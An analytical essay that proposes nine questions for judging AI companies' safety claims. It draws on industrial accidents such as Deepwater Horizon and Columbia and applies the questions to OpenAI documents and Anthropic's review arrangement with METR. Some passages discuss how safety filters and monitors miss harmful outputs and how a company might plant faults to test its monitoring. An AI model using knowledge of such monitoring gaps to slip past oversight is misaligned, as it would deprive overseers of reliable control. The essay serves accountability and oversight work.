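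A standard set in advance helps only if somebody is willing to apply it, because people sometimes explain away a test result that reveals danger. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, its crew tested the cement seal at the bottom of the well by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe. If the pressure rose again, the seal was leaking. It rose repeatedly. The crew attributed this to a previously unknown "bladder effect", then accepted a steady reading from a different pipe as a pass. Rae and Alexander point out that the result would not have counted as a pass if the crew had applied the test's criteria strictly.

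NASA's engineers made a different mistake before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Foam had repeatedly broken off one part of the fuel tank during launches, and the engineers calculated a 1% chance that it would happen on the next flight. They had left out several known foam losses and counted flights with no record as flights with no loss. A later review put the chance at about 10%.

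Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that make such mistakes more likely. Several could easily arise at an AI company, including a strong prior belief that the product is safe, defining success as finding nothing, and having too little time to fix any problems found. A red team that starts work a week before an announced launch faces all three. Rae and Alexander offer these conditions as hypotheses, since they studied only four accidents, which they chose partly because beliefs about safety had played a large role. They can't say how common probative blindness is. To find out, they propose studying organizations that have not had accidents and asking how often safety work leads to a significant change in a design or operation.

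### Commitments a careless company would avoid

A costly signal is a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price if it doesn't follow through. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, describes four kinds and gives AI examples:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, for instance by building test facilities.
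- Installment costs fall due later, as with continuing verification of a system.
- Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the sender can recover them over time. Investment in models that are easier to interpret is one example.

A signal of safety can distinguish a careful company from a careless one only if it costs the careless one more. A television campaign about safety costs both the same. Suppose a company could win $50 million in contracts by letting outside assessors publish whatever they find, but a damning report would cost it $200 million. A careful company that puts the chance of such a report at 5% expects to lose $10 million, so it lets the assessors in. A careless company that puts the chance at 60% expects to lose $120 million, so it keeps them out.

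Inviting outside assessors is a costly signal that separates careful companies from careless ones only if the careless ones know they are careless. A company misled by tests that miss its problems will also expect a good report, so it will invite assessors too. The invitation is therefore evidence of the company's confidence, and the assessors still have to find out whether that confidence is justified.

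Signals can also lose their meaning. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) recommends asking how hard it would be to send a signal without doing what it stands for, and how perverse incentives might change its meaning. Outside evaluation of AI companies may be an example. Anthropic says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. If all the leading companies make that pledge, it no longer helps a customer choose between them, and the customer has to compare the terms of the evaluations, such as whether the company can block publication.

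A public commitment constrains a company only to the extent that breaking it would harm the company. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it faced criticism but no fine. Breaking the commitment would have cost Anthropic more if its contracts had let customers leave without penalty when it broke a safety commitment.

### Nine questions

1. Which system, use and environment is the claim about? A result may not carry over to another version or setting. GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell of a 787 battery and concluded from what happened that a short circuit would not spread to other cells. But it had tested a development unit, below the battery's maximum operating temperature, in a setup that did not fully match the installation on the plane.

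2. What could go wrong, and who could be hurt? Nobody can check a safeguard against a danger that nobody has written down. In 2009, Australia's government began paying for home insulation. People had raised concerns about training and workplace safety while officials were planning the program, but the final risk register left these out. Four installers died.

3. How much risk is acceptable, who decided, and did they decide before seeing the results? Someone who decides afterwards can accept whatever the tests show. When foam caused what was then the largest area of damage to a shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, NASA closed the matter as an "accepted risk".

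4. How often does each safeguard fail, and how often do they fail together? A company can list five layers of defense without knowing whether the last four add anything.

5. What evidence against the claim has the company reported? Serious testing of a complicated product nearly always finds something wrong. If a company reports no weaknesses, either the testers did not look very hard or somebody left their findings out.

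6. Can an outsider check the claim and publish the result? The outsider needs to see more than the company's own analysis. For the 787, the electronics company Thales relied on GS Yuasa's figures, Boeing relied on Thales's analysis, and the FAA reviewed Boeing's. Four organizations seemed to agree that the battery was safe, but they were all relying on the same few tests.

7. Could the result have stopped or changed a release, and has that ever happened? If no result would have made a difference, the testing was only for show. A company's history helps here, because it is easy to say that a bad result would have mattered.

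8. Has the company revisited the claim since the last incident or major change? The Australian program was originally going to use a few large contractors, who would train their own workers. The government switched to paying householders, who could hire small firms, but officials did not update the risk register to match.

9. If the company has given a borrowed term a new meaning, does it say so where readers will notice? Otherwise, readers will assume the old meaning and give the company credit for work it has not done.

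The answers shouldn't be added up into a score, because a company could do well on eight questions and still be willing to accept a terrible risk.

### Three cases

The table applies the questions to OpenAI's general statement about layered defenses, its ChatGPT Images 2.0 system card, and Anthropic's arrangement with METR. For the METR arrangement, the claim to examine is that outsiders are checking Anthropic's assessments of its own risks, not that a model is safe.

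| Question | OpenAI's general statement | ChatGPT Images 2.0 system card | Anthropic and METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| System, use and environment | No particular system | One product in two modes; almost any use | Anthropic's models and safety practices |
| Hazards and people at risk | Only broad kinds of harm | Kinds of prohibited image | Mainly catastrophic risks |
| Acceptable risk | No level stated | No level stated | Anthropic judges; no numerical limit |
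| Failure rates and independence | None given | Miss rates for each layer and for both together | No overall rates; METR found weaknesses in the monitoring |
| Contrary evidence | Admits that safeguards have gaps | Shows that up to one bad image in eight gets past the filters | METR publishes its disagreements |
| Outside checks | Too general to check | Readers can redo the arithmetic but not the test | METR can check and publish; Anthropic can redact |
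| Effect on releases | None shown | None shown | METR can't stop a release and is not known to have changed one |
| Updates | OpenAI describes later failures in other posts | The next system card has less detail on the layers | Repeated reviews since October 2025 |
| Redefined terms | Doesn't mention that nuclear layers must be independent | Explains which percentage measures the filters | Anthropic compares METR to bank examiners, who have more power |

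OpenAI published both the general statement, which does badly on nearly every question, and the system card, which does well on several. Neither document alone is enough to show whether the company as a whole is safety-washing or being open about safety. The statement describes principles, so its lack of test results is a serious fault only if OpenAI or a customer treats it as evidence that a product is safe.

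The card's most important omission is the level of acceptable risk. Readers learn how often the filters missed violating images, but not what miss rate OpenAI would have considered too high.

The statement is also weak evidence, because a careless company could publish the same sentences at no risk. The system card was riskier to publish, since critics can quote its figures for years. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is probably the riskiest of the three. Anthropic can end it, as Gyges pointed out, but journalists would ask why, and Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing what it has already found.

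METR has found fault with evidence it reviewed. In May 2026, it criticized a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence that its models were not close to automating research. METR objected to the small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

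METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. But Anthropic had released the model, Claude Opus 4.6, about three months earlier, so the review came too late to affect the release decision. The dates in METR's *Updates* show a similar delay for Anthropic's August risk report, which METR reviewed in October and November. METR also tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, so a bad result could have led Anthropic to delay the model, though METR had no power to require a delay.

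Anthropic's own documents also vary. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the August report with the private one that METR read. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to two and how unsure the company was. This matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers to a doubling in the speed of AI progress. Readers know about the difference only because an outsider saw both versions and could write about it.

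### Four objections

Some honest early work would do badly on these questions. A small team that has just built a new monitor may not know its failure rate, and may never have had a release to stop. That is no reason to accuse the team of anything, because the evidence a company needs depends on how much it claims. The team could write: "We tried the monitor on 200 recorded sessions. It missed 30 of the 80 that contained bad behavior, and we don't know how it will do on new ones." This claims very little and answers several of the questions.

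Researchers can also decline credit for oversight they haven't provided. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older post, explains that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Feakins and colleagues accept that AI researchers who write about safety cases are evidently not trying to produce rubber-stamp documents, and credit the evaluation methods with "significant rigour". A new company should get the benefit of the doubt about its record, but it can still say which result would have made it delay.

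The second objection, that a determined company could satisfy most of the questions on paper, is harder to answer. The company could list only hazards it has already dealt with, choose a limit it knows it can meet, and report a few harmless weaknesses to look candid. Brundage and colleagues worry that AI audits could turn into "a checkbox exercise". The Australian insulation program shows how this can happen. Officials told the responsible minister that there had been a "comprehensive risk assessment". At the later inquiry, the consultants who had run it said they were not experts in the risks and that the department had identified them. The department's representatives said they weren't experts either and had hired the consultants for their expertise.

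Companies can fake answers to any list of questions, but some answers are much harder to fake than others. A company can write a list of hazards in an afternoon. It is harder to fake a critical report by someone the company couldn't silence, or a pause that delayed a product its customers were waiting for. Tests that other people can repeat also help. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

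A company can also test its own safety work by planting a fault. It might switch off a filter on a few test accounts without telling the monitoring team, then record how long the team takes to notice. If nobody notices within a month, the monitoring would probably miss a real failure too. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters was an accidental test of this kind.

Another objection is that the older industries don't always meet these standards either. The Boeing 787's makers had a defined system and a numerical target set beforehand, and the FAA reviewed their analysis, but a failure they had judged extremely unlikely happened twice in the first 52,000 flight hours. The Boeing 737 MAX and the Nimrod aircraft had also been through formal safety reviews. Rae and Alexander cite earlier work suggesting that in about 20% of accidents, people failed to identify a hazard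 that their safety work could reasonably have revealed. They think many, perhaps most, organizations that work with safety-critical systems have the conditions that lead to probative blindness.

These failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who treats an industry's name as proof of quality. "We test our models the way aviation tests planes" would be weak evidence even if true, because aviation has also relied on bad tests. But the questions don't depend on older industries always behaving well. Investigators asked similar questions after the accidents and criticized the companies for their answers. In the 787 investigation, they found that the safety assessment had relied on important assumptions without properly stating and justifying them, and an AI company that does this deserves the same criticism.

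A company may have good reasons to keep some evidence secret. Anthropic says some of its information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Sharing secrets with evaluators also gives attackers more places to steal them from. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

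A company can keep evidence confidential and still disclose that it has withheld something. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. For an earlier review, METR had seen five passages that Anthropic left out of the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Readers can't check METR's reasoning about the withheld material, but they know that it exists and that someone outside the company has read it. Brundage and colleagues suggest going further, with summaries for the public and full audit reports for boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators.

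Anthropic refused a request of this kind when Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked about the redactions in METR's November assessment. On 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied that the company could not give the committee the full report or the redacted information because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

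The reason may be sound, but parliamentary committees can take evidence in private, and the letter doesn't explain why that wouldn't be safe enough. An official who can't see the evidence should give METR's conclusion considerable weight as the judgment of informed outsiders, but less than a result that others have checked.

### What an outsider can find out

Anyone can check the public documents to see which system and use a claim covers, which hazards the company names, and whether it has published a limit on acceptable risk. It is harder to tell when the company set that limit. An old version of a policy can show that the limit existed before the tests, but a limit first published with the results may also have been set earlier. A reader who knows or looks up the engineering meaning of a term can also tell whether the company has redefined it.

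An outsider can see the failure rates and contrary evidence a company has published, but not what it has left out. The Images 2.0 card had enough detail for readers to check whether the layers failed independently. Most documents lack that detail, and a missing figure could mean that nobody measured it or that the result was embarrassing.

The terms of outside assessments are often partly public. METR, for example, discloses that it is funded by donations but has received free model access from companies it evaluates. Companies also sometimes announce that a test result changed a release, as when OpenAI paused work on GPT-6 Astra. If a company has never announced a delay, it may have found nothing serious in its tests, or it may not have acted on what it found.

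Public documents are least useful for finding out whether safeguards are still working. A company can update a policy every month without checking that its filters are on, and readers can't tell this from the new date. A large customer can use a contract to ask for the latest miss rates, the date of the last check, and an example of a result that changed a product. If one supplier answers and another refuses, the refusal is some evidence about the second supplier's safety work, especially if the customer has offered to keep the answers confidential.
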